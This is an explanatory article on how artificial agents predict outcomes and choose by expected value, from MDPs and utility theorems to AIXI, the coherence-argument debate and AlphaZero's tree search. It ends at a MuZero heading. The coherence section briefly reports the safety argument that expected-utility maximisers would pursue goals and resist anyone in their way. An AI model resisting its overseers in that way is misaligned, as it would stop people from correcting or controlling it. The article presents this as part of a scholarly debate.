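# How artificial agents predict the consequences of their actions and choose by outcomes

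## What it means to choose by predicted outcomes

An artificial agent is a system that receives observations and selects actions that affect its surroundings. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate a computer are all agents. An agent can choose an action by predicting what each available action would lead to, assigning a value to each prediction, and taking the action with the highest-valued prediction. Much of the vocabulary for this process comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act over many steps.

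The procedure has four steps:

1. List the actions open to the agent.
2. Predict the outcomes of each, an outcome being a state of the world, or a sequence of states, that follows the action.
3. Value the predicted outcomes.
4. Take the action with the highest value.

After acting, the agent usually starts again from the first step, since it has new observations. Working systems rarely keep the steps this separate. For example, a chess program cannot list every line of play, so a search algorithm uses the first predictions and valuations to decide which moves to examine further.

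For example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel can take a quick ramp or a slow, safe corridor. On the ramp, it has a 90% chance of delivering the parcel, worth 10, and a 10% chance of falling, worth −50 because of repairs that follow ten steps later. The corridor guarantees delivery, but the parcel arrives late, so this outcome is worth only 6. To compare the routes, the robot computes the expected value of each by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

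$$\text{ramp: } 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{corridor: } 1 \times 6 = 6$$

So it takes the corridor. Over a hundred trips, the ramp would lead to about ninety deliveries and ten falls, for a total of 900 − 500 = 400, while the corridor would total 600.

An agent choosing under uncertainty needs more than a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, as Yudkowsky notes in the article *Consequentialist cognition*. The robot would rank quick delivery above slow delivery and slow delivery above a fall whether the loss from a fall were 5 or 5,000, but it should take the ramp if the loss is 5. The agent therefore needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent can compare gambles by their expected value. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which such numbers exist.

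### Consequentialist cognition and the moral theory

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them, call this way of deciding "consequentialist cognition" or "consequentialism". Yudkowsky defines it as selecting policies based on their predicted consequences and a preference over those consequences. A chess program that searches far ahead does this, but only within chess. People can link predictions across domains. They can foresee that a chess move will help them win a game, that winning the game will win them a tournament, and that they can use the prize money to rent a car and fetch milk from the supermarket. Anyone who argues that an agent "wants Y and will therefore do X" assumes that the agent can make this kind of forecast, at least about X and Y.

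Yudkowsky appears to have coined the usage. A commenter in a forum thread listed under *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* thought so, and traced it to his 2007 essay *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*. The essay describes an experiment in which a researcher locks food in a transparent box, locks the key to that box in a second transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A second chain of five boxes leads to no food. The animal chooses between two keys, one for each chain, and chimpanzees can learn to pick the right one. Yudkowsky counted this as reasoning backwards from a goal to an action, and knew of no non-primate species that could do it.

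Consequentialism is also the name of a moral theory about right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the most prominent form of the theory holds that whether an act is right depends only on the consequences of the act itself or of something connected with it, such as the motive behind it or a general rule that calls for acts of its kind. The theory is easily confused with choosing by predicted outcomes, but an agent can accept the theory or choose that way without doing both.

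A person can accept consequentialism as a moral theory without using it as a procedure for making decisions. Most consequentialist philosophers offer their principle as a standard of rightness and do not expect people to apply it before each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the principle to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers need not calculate forces to plan a shot. Utilitarians regularly argue that most people should not calculate utilities in most circumstances, because they would miscalculate and do harm.

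An agent can also follow this procedure without any morality, because the four steps don't specify what the agent should value in the third. The delivery robot counts parcels and repair bills, and a thief who carefully plans a burglary is also choosing by predicted outcomes.

The moral theory also leaves open whether to judge an act by its actual consequences or by those that were foreseen or foreseeable. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether Alice acts wrongly if she buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. A method of deciding has to rely on predicted consequences, because the agent can't know the actual ones when it chooses. A robot that takes the ramp and arrives safely has still chosen badly if its real chance of falling was 10%.

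### The formal model

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of acting step after step under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- A set of states, $S$. For the robot: at the fork, parcel delivered, fallen, under repair.
- A set of actions, $A$. At the fork: ramp or corridor.
- Transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the chance that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the robot, $P(\text{fallen} \mid \text{fork}, \text{ramp}) = 0.1$.
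- A reward function, $R(s, a)$: the number, on average, that scores what happens at the step where the agent takes $a$ in $s$.
- A discount factor, $\gamma$ (gamma), from 0 to 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A modeller can always meet this condition by including the relevant history in the state. For example, the robot's repairs come due ten steps after a fall, so the "fallen" state has to include a count of the steps since the fall.

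An agent's world model is its estimate of the world's transition probabilities, and the difference between the two is model error. The term "world model" is also used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. For choosing among actions, the important ability is predicting what comes next from a situation and an action. An agent with this ability can perform what researchers call a rollout, simulating a sequence of steps without carrying them out. Learning is model-based if it uses an explicit world model to choose or train actions, and model-free if it doesn't.

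A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A policy that always picks the same action in a given state is a special case. To score a policy one needs the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

This sum is the return. Chance affects it, so the value function averages over everything that might happen:

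$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ \pi\,\right]$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Unlike reward, which covers a single step, value includes the rewards expected later. The robot gets no reward for the first few metres of the corridor, but they have value because of the delivery at the other end.

The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

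$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big[\, R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \,\Big]$$

This equation contains all four steps of the procedure. The agent considers each action $a$, uses $P$ to predict the next states, values the action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads, and takes the maximum. The equation also turns a sum over an endless future into a relation between one step and the next, which many learning algorithms depend on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, describes choosing a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility.

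The discount factor keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, provided the rewards are bounded, and it encourages the agent to finish sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, which gives a rough planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. In Murphy's example, an agent that acts every tenth of a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ looks ahead about 20 steps, or two seconds.

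Neither extreme of the discount factor $\gamma$ works well. Murphy illustrates this with a column of three squares that has a dead end at the top and a goal, worth 1, at the bottom. An agent on the middle square can move up or down. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent is myopic, meaning that it counts only the immediate result of an action, and both moves are worth 0 because neither reaches the goal at once. With $\gamma = 1$ both are worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still turn back and reach the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going down is worth 0.9 and going up about 0.73, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route.

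### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent often does not know which state it is in, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. A robot in a maze, for example, sees only what is in front of it, and doors in many different places may look the same. Researchers describe such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which each state produces an observation $o$ with some probability $P(o \mid s)$, and the agent's policy depends on its whole history of observations and actions.

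The agent can compress that history into a belief state, $b(s)$, the probability it gives to each state it might be in. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it revises the belief:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

The sum on the right is a prediction of where the action has probably led. The factor in front of it then raises the probability of states that fit the new observation and lowers the rest. (The sign $\propto$ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.) In principle, the belief state holds everything in the history that matters for choosing well. Murphy calls computing it and the best policy exactly "wildly intractable", so practical systems use approximations.

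The delivery robot example shows how much an observation can be worth. Suppose the robot's 10% chance of falling on the ramp is an average over wet and dry days. The ramp is wet one day in four, and the chance of a fall is 25% when it is wet and 5% when it is dry. A robot that cannot tell wet from dry should take the corridor every day, which is worth 6. The ramp is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 on a dry day and −5 on a wet day. A robot with a moisture sensor would take the ramp on dry days and the corridor on wet ones, and average 6.75, which is 0.75 more than it would get without the sensor.

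### Three ways to get the wrong answer

The corridor is the right choice for the robot without a sensor, but the robot can carry out all four steps without an arithmetic error and still take the ramp.

The robot's world model may be wrong. If the model puts the chance of a fall at 2%, the ramp seems to be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8. Its horizon may also be too short. If the robot looks only five steps ahead and the repairs come later, it leaves them out and values the ramp at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Finally, its values may be wrong. If whoever wrote its valuation left out the repairs, the robot still values the ramp at 9, even though it predicts the repairs correctly.

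| The robot's calculation | Chance of a fall | Value of a fall | Ramp | Corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | −50 | 4 | 6 | corridor |
| Model error | 2% | −50 | 8.8 | 6 | ramp |
| Horizon of five steps | 10% | 0 | 9 | 6 | ramp |
| Repairs missing from the values | 10% | 0 | 9 | 6 | ramp |

How large does each error have to be before it changes the choice? For the model, let $p$ be the chance of a fall. The two routes tie when

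$$10(1-p) - 50p = 6, \quad\text{so}\quad 60p = 4 \quad\text{and}\quad p = \tfrac{1}{15} \approx 6.7\%.$$

A robot that estimates 7% is off by three percentage points but still goes the right way. If it estimates 6%, it wrongly takes the ramp. An error changes the choice only if it moves the estimate across the break-even point, so a model can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right choice.

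The other two failures also change the choice only past a threshold. With the true 10% chance of a fall, the routes tie when repairs cost 30, so valuing them at 35 would be a large error but would not change the choice. For the horizon, suppose the robot has no sharp cut-off but discounts the repairs over ten steps and counts the delivery in full. The ramp is then worth $9 - 5\gamma^{10}$, which exceeds 6 once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.95. By the rule of thumb above, that discount factor corresponds to a horizon of 20 steps, so discounting can change the choice even when the repairs are well within the horizon.

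An observer could not tell these failures apart, because in each case the robot takes the ramp and, nine times out of ten, arrives early. But they need different fixes. More data on falls corrects the model, though it doesn't help a robot that ignores everything after five steps. If the robot gives repairs no weight, extending its horizon to include them won't change its choice.

### Three views of the procedure

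One view is that agents should be built to choose this way, with an explicit world model and a search for the action with the highest expected value. A second view is that agents can act well without explicit prediction. A program that has learned the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may simply repeat what won before. Yudkowsky calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist" and observes that the difference shows when the environment changes. A third view favours keeping the predictions without the maximising, for example in a system that only answers questions or one that imitates a person. Yudkowsky doubts that this is easy, because users will ask the question-answerer for plans, and a system that imitates a planner must somehow represent the planning. The disagreement is partly factual, about whether capable agents end up containing a predictive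 model whatever their designers intended, and whether present language-model agents foresee the results of their actions. It is also about how much damage model errors cause, how far ahead an agent should plan, how it can predict other agents and itself, and whether anyone can specify a good outcome well enough for an agent to maximise it.

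## The case for maximising expected value

The case for building agents that search for the action with the highest expected value starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The delivery robot's ramp is a lottery between a quick delivery and a fall, and its corridor is a lottery with one certain outcome. The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences meet four axioms:

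- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.
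- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when there is a fixed chance that it will get a third lottery, Z, whichever of the two it picks.

The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the conclusion this way. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$L \succeq M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

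Here $L(\omega)$ is the probability of outcome $\omega$ in lottery $L$, and $L \succeq M$ means that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$. The agent behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the lottery with the highest average. No such assignment of numbers exists for an agent that breaks any of the axioms.

The robot's utilities can be derived by assigning 1 to its best outcome, a quick delivery, and 0 to its worst, a fall. By continuity, some gamble between those two is exactly as good for the robot as a slow delivery. On the figures used so far, that gamble has a 14/15 chance of a quick delivery and a 1/15 chance of a fall, which is the break-even point found earlier, so a slow delivery has a utility of 14/15. By independence, replacing a slow delivery with that gamble in any lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Every lottery is therefore equivalent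 to some gamble between a quick delivery and a fall, and the lottery's expected utility is the chance of a quick delivery in that gamble. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and multiplying the utilities by 60 and subtracting 50 gives the original values of 10, 6 and −50.

### Money pumps and personal probabilities

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should meet the axioms. The usual argument is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. Suppose a warehouse robot prefers loading bay B to bay A, bay C to bay B, and bay A to bay C, and will spend one unit of battery charge on each move to a bay it prefers. If it starts in A with 100 units and moves to B, then C, then back to A, it has 97 units left. Its preferences haven't changed, so it repeats the loop, and after 33 laps it has one unit left. A robot that ranked the three bays from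 best to worst would stop at its favourite after at most two moves.

Going round the bays is a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, staying put) is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

People find independence less compelling than transitivity. In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance of a million, which both options include in the first choice and neither includes in the second. Under independence, that difference should not affect which option people prefer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) lists this as a case where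 maximising expected utility is unintuitive. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent that violates independence can still make decisions, but its choices may shift in odd ways as the probabilities in its world model change.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table. A robot at the foot of a ramp has only its own estimate of the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this case in 1954 by instead constructing the agent's probabilities from its preferences, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

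We can infer an agent's probabilities from its choices between bets. Suppose we offer a robot a choice between a prize if it falls on a ramp and the same prize if a wheel with 100 numbers stops on one of the first $n$. If the robot switches from the first bet to the second as $n$ passes 2, it is acting as if the chance of a fall were about 2%. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility with one set of probabilities and one utility function.

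Savage's theorem extends the case for maximising expected value to agents in the real world, but it doesn't require their probabilities to be accurate. The robot that put the chance of a fall on the ramp at 2%, when it was really 10%, can satisfy every one of Savage's axioms, because they concern only how its preferences fit together.

### AIXI, the limiting case

AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the most ambitious answer to what an agent should believe if it starts out knowing nothing about its environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) builds it from familiar parts. Bellman's equation already shows how to choose well when the true probabilities are known, and an agent that doesn't know them can replace them with a weighted mixture of hypotheses. AIXI's mixture includes every computable environment, with more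 weight on the simple ones.

The whole agent fits on one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- Each $q$ is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight.
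- The condition under the last sum keeps only some of the programs. $U$ is a universal computer. A program stays in if, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it outputs exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in the sequence. For steps in the past, those are the observations and rewards the agent really received, so any program that got one wrong drops out.
- The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step, $k$, to the planning horizon, $m$.
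- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum averages over what the agent might observe next, and each maximum picks the best action once it has observed it.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the first action of the best plan.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the delivery robot has seen. One is 10 bits long and outputs a safe trip up the ramp. The other is 12 bits long and outputs a fall. The first gets four times the weight of the second, so the robot assigns a 20% chance to a fall, values the ramp at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and takes the corridor. If it tried the ramp and arrived safely, it would rule out the second program and its estimate would change.

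These programs are deterministic, but *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) shows that acting on this mixture is the same as acting on a mixture over a much larger set of environments that include randomness. The agent can therefore account for chance events, such as slipping on a ramp.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights. In a particular environment, another agent may well do better. For example, a robot programmed for one warehouse will outperform AIXI there at first, because AIXI still has to learn about the warehouse. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language can be long in another.

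No computer can run the formula. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run for ever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. A computer can keep adding weight as more programs produce their outputs, but it can't tell how much is still missing. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) classifies several versions of the mixture by how far they are from being computable, and for some of them a computer can't produce a series of guesses that converges on the answer. Planning would be a problem even if the mixture were computable, because with two actions and two possible observations at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering $4^{20}$ sequences, about a trillion.

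Researchers have built simplified versions of the scheme. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes one way to make it computable, by giving low probability to environments that take a lot of computation to simulate. Hutter reports that an approximation from 2011 learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These results support the approach, though all three games are small and have a clear score.

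AIXI receives its rewards from outside and cannot check that they reward the right thing. It also treats itself as separate from the world it predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to fix the second problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with agents that also predict their own actions.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Writers on AI safety have used the theorems to make a bolder claim. They argue that advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies and will therefore maximise expected utility, which will lead them to pursue goals in the world and resist anyone who gets in the way. Much of the worry about powerful AI has been based on these arguments, known as coherence arguments.

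The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the middle step is empty. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The first premise is easy to prove. If outcomes are whole histories of observations and actions, a utility function can give a history one point for each step at which the agent does what it would in fact have done, and no points for any other step. The agent's own behaviour then gets the maximum score.

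This justifies even the behaviour of the robot that drained its battery going round the loading bays. If the outcome is "in bay A with 97 units of charge", the robot has lost three units for nothing, but if it is the whole trip, and the robot values trips of that kind, then the robot has achieved an outcome it values.

Defining utility over histories is standard practice, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives its agents utility functions of this kind from the start. So the theorem doesn't rule anything out until somebody has specified what counts as an outcome, and the axioms don't specify it.

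Shah's point is correct as logic, and most of his critics grant it.

Critics answer that the missing limit on behaviour comes from something other than the axioms. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that agents are under pressure to become goal-directed, a weaker claim than the proof others had claimed. An agent with half-formed, conflicting goals gets less of what it favours than it could, so it has a reason to resolve the conflict. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise grants that any behaviour can count as coherent, but still predicts some pressure towards coherence.

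Levine names two sources of that pressure. Competition eliminates agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions against an explicit objective. If a developer scores the warehouse robot on deliveries and battery use, every pointless lap lowers its score, so training will tend to remove any preference for going round in circles, though such a preference is possible in theory.

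This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how the agent is trained. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that coherence arguments assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes. A developer could also penalise certain acts regardless of their outcomes, and training would then push the agent to avoid those acts even when they would produce more value. Levine adds that agents often don't adopt their training reward as their own goal, especially in conditions unlike those they trained in.

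Coherence also takes computation, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales's argument that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can require a lot of it and bring only limited benefits. If nobody ever offers the robot a certain series of trades, training need not make it consistent about them.

### Must a competent agent be able to compare everything?

Thornley objects to the first step of the coherence argument. He went through the theorems cited in its support and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. For example, an agent that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance would pay $0.60 for a ticket that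 pays $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, and so lose $0.20 whatever the weather. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom in dispute. An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to choose something. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If a collector were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it might be more realistic to allow for such cases, in a passage that the economists Karni and Vierø quote at the start of a paper on measuring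 incompleteness.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 that there is a money pump for gaps in preferences too. The collector has the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. The dealer then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. She may accept that as well, and if she does, she has lost a dollar. But her preferences don't require her to make either trade.

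She can also protect herself by following a rule never to choose anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for all four axioms, but those for the other three assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences.

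One commenter on *there are no coherence theorems* found completeness perfectly reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system without it. *Why Not Subagents?* relays another reply, an argument that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to close them. For example, an agent might consist of two subagents, one for speed and one for safety, each with a veto. Two offers are equally likely to arrive. One is worth 10 to speed and −1 to safety, and the other is the reverse. Without an agreement, one subagent vetoes whichever offer comes, and neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each can expect (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. Both therefore have a reason to agree, and once they do, the agent can rank offers that it couldn't rank before.

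The argument shows that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off even when nobody is running a money pump. It doesn't show that the gaps must disappear, because it depends on the agent foreseeing the offers and being able to commit itself in advance. The theorems also don't settle the practical question of whether a developer could train an agent to keep its gaps.

Gaps in preferences are also easy to miss. Developers usually train AI systems on human preferences by asking people to pick the better of two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this doesn't let people say the two are incomparable. Tests of the systems themselves can miss gaps too. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computes utilities from language models' preferences, and calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive.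 To tell a gap from a tie, a tester would have to improve one option slightly, as with the collector's dollar, and see whether the model's choice changes.

### What choices reveal about knowledge

An observer who fits a utility function to a perfectly coherent agent's choices still can't tell what the agent knows. A robot that takes the ramp may be underestimating the chance of a fall, or it may know the chance and give falls too little weight. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two. Some theorems show that an observer can recover the model, but they assume that the observer knows the goal or can test the agent on many goals. The robot may not even have a world model, since a table with "ramp" written next to every situation would produce the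 same choices.

The theorems establish that someone who can compare all the possible outcomes, and has settled on probabilities for them, should weight each outcome's utility by its probability and take the action with the highest total, or else give up one of the axioms. That is a good reason to build a planner that maximises expected utility once its model and values are sound, but it isn't evidence that they are sound. An engineer can find the fault in the robot that circles the loading bays by examining its preferences, but to find out that a 2% chance of falling should be 10%, someone has to send robots up the ramp and count how many fall.

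## How planning agents search through predicted futures

Counting falls gives the robot a better world model, but the robot still has to use it to find a good plan. As with AIXI, the robot has far too many possible plans to try them all, so practical planners try a tiny fraction and concentrate on the promising ones.

Murphy distinguishes two kinds of planning by when the agent plans. In decision-time planning, the agent searches its model each time it has to act. In background planning, it uses the model to train a policy, then acts on the policy without searching.

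### Receding-horizon planning

A wheeled robot often has to choose quantities, such as how far to turn each wheel, so it has infinitely many possible action sequences. The simplest way to plan is random shooting, which draws some sequences at random, rolls each one out in the model, and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The cross-entropy method improves on this by using the best sequences from one round to decide where to sample in the next.

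```
given: current state s, world model M, plan length H
mean, spread <- first guess for a sequence of H actions
repeat for several rounds:
    draw N action sequences at random around mean, using spread
    for each sequence:
        roll it out in M, starting from s
        score it by its predicted rewards
    keep the K sequences with the highest scores
    mean, spread <- mean and spread of those K sequences
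carry out the first action of mean
observe the new state and start again from the top
```

Suppose the delivery robot has to stop at a mark 3 metres ahead, and a plan consists of two moves, each some distance forwards or backwards. The search starts with a mean of 0 for both moves and draws six plans. The model predicts that they would end at 0.1, 1.8, −0.5, 2.2, −1.3 and 0.9 metres. The best two plans end at 2.2 metres (moves of 0.9 and 1.3) and 1.8 metres (moves of 1.2 and 0.6). Their moves average 1.05 and 0.95 metres, so the next six plans will end somewhere around 2 metres. Real planners draw many more plans per round, partly because the best two can be so alike that the search narrows before it reaches the mark.

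The robot then makes only the first move, checks its position, and plans again. This is called receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. If the floor is slippery and the robot moves 0.8 metres instead of the predicted 1.05, the next plan starts from 0.8, so the error doesn't carry over into the rest of the trip.

A plan of $H$ steps leaves out everything after step $H$. Many planners therefore add an estimate of the value of the state in which the plan ends:

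$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_k \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H)$$

The hats mark predictions, so $\hat r_k$ is the reward the model predicts at step $k$, and $\hat V(\hat s_H)$ is the value a trained network gives to the predicted final state.

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced PlaNet, an early planner that worked from images. PlaNet had no policy or value network, so it chose every action by searching a learned model with the cross-entropy method. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a recent planner that adds a value estimate to the same search. On six simulated control tasks, it came first on four and second on the other two. Its average score over the course of training was 10.3% higher than that of TD-MPC2, a strong earlier planner. Its developers ran this comparison themselves, and the tasks are a standard set that involves controlling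 small simulated bodies, which is very different from working in a warehouse.

Scoring fixed sequences of actions ignores what the agent could learn along the way, and replanning can't always correct for this. In an example adapted from Murphy, a lift takes the delivery robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. On the first floor, turning left gives a reward of 30 and turning right gives nothing. On the second floor, the rewards are reversed. Staying on the ground floor gives 20. The sequence "lift, then left" is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, and so is "lift, then right", so the planner keeps the robot on the ground floor. But a robot that took the lift could read the floor number before turning and get 30 every time. Replanning after the first action doesn't help, because the robot has already passed up the lift.

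### Tree search in AlphaZero

A tree search avoids this mistake because it plans a separate continuation for each thing that might happen next, which in a board game mostly means each of the opponent's possible replies. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained it entirely on games against itself (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

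AlphaZero has the rules of the game built in, so its world model is perfect. It also has a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each position until the search reaches one that is not yet in the tree.
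2. Expansion. Add that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation. Have the network estimate the result from there, and give a probability to each move.
4. Backup. Go back along the path and add the estimate to the running average of every move on it.

The score in the selection step has to balance moves that look good so far against moves the search has barely tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the formula for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's constants for board games:

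$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\; P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average estimate for move $a$ so far, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network assigns to it, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high $P(s,a)$ and shrinks as the search tries them. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, reaching 1.29 after 800 simulations.

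Suppose a position has two moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Estimates run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and an untried move has $Q = 0$. Both scores start at zero, and in this example the tie goes to the move with the higher probability, which is A.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | New estimate | Average for A (visits) | Average for B (visits) |
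|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 (1) | – |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | A | 0.10 | 0.30 (2) | – |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | B | 0.60 | 0.30 (2) | 0.60 (1) |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | B | 0.70 | 0.30 (2) | 0.65 (2) |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | B | 0.65 | 0.30 (2) | 0.65 (3) |

The second simulation, which matters most, goes past A to one of the opponent's replies, where the network puts the expected result at only 0.1. This lowers the average for A to 0.3. In the third simulation, A scores 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √2/3 = 0.65, while B, still untried, scores 1.25 × 0.4 × √2 = 0.71. So the search turns to B, whose expected result does not drop as A's did. If the search stopped here, the program would play B, the move with more visits, although the network alone preferred A.

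The search result also becomes training data. The network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ should come closer to the shares of visits $\boldsymbol\pi$ (here 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B), and its estimate $v$ should come closer to the final result of the game, $z$, which counts as −1, 0 or +1. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, AlphaZero's training minimises

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

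A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better training targets. With thousands of specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network kept the search away from bad moves.

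Murphy points out that an agent trained only against its current self can overfit to that opponent, and that people have beaten "superhuman" Go programs by exploiting their weaknesses.

### MuZero learns its own model

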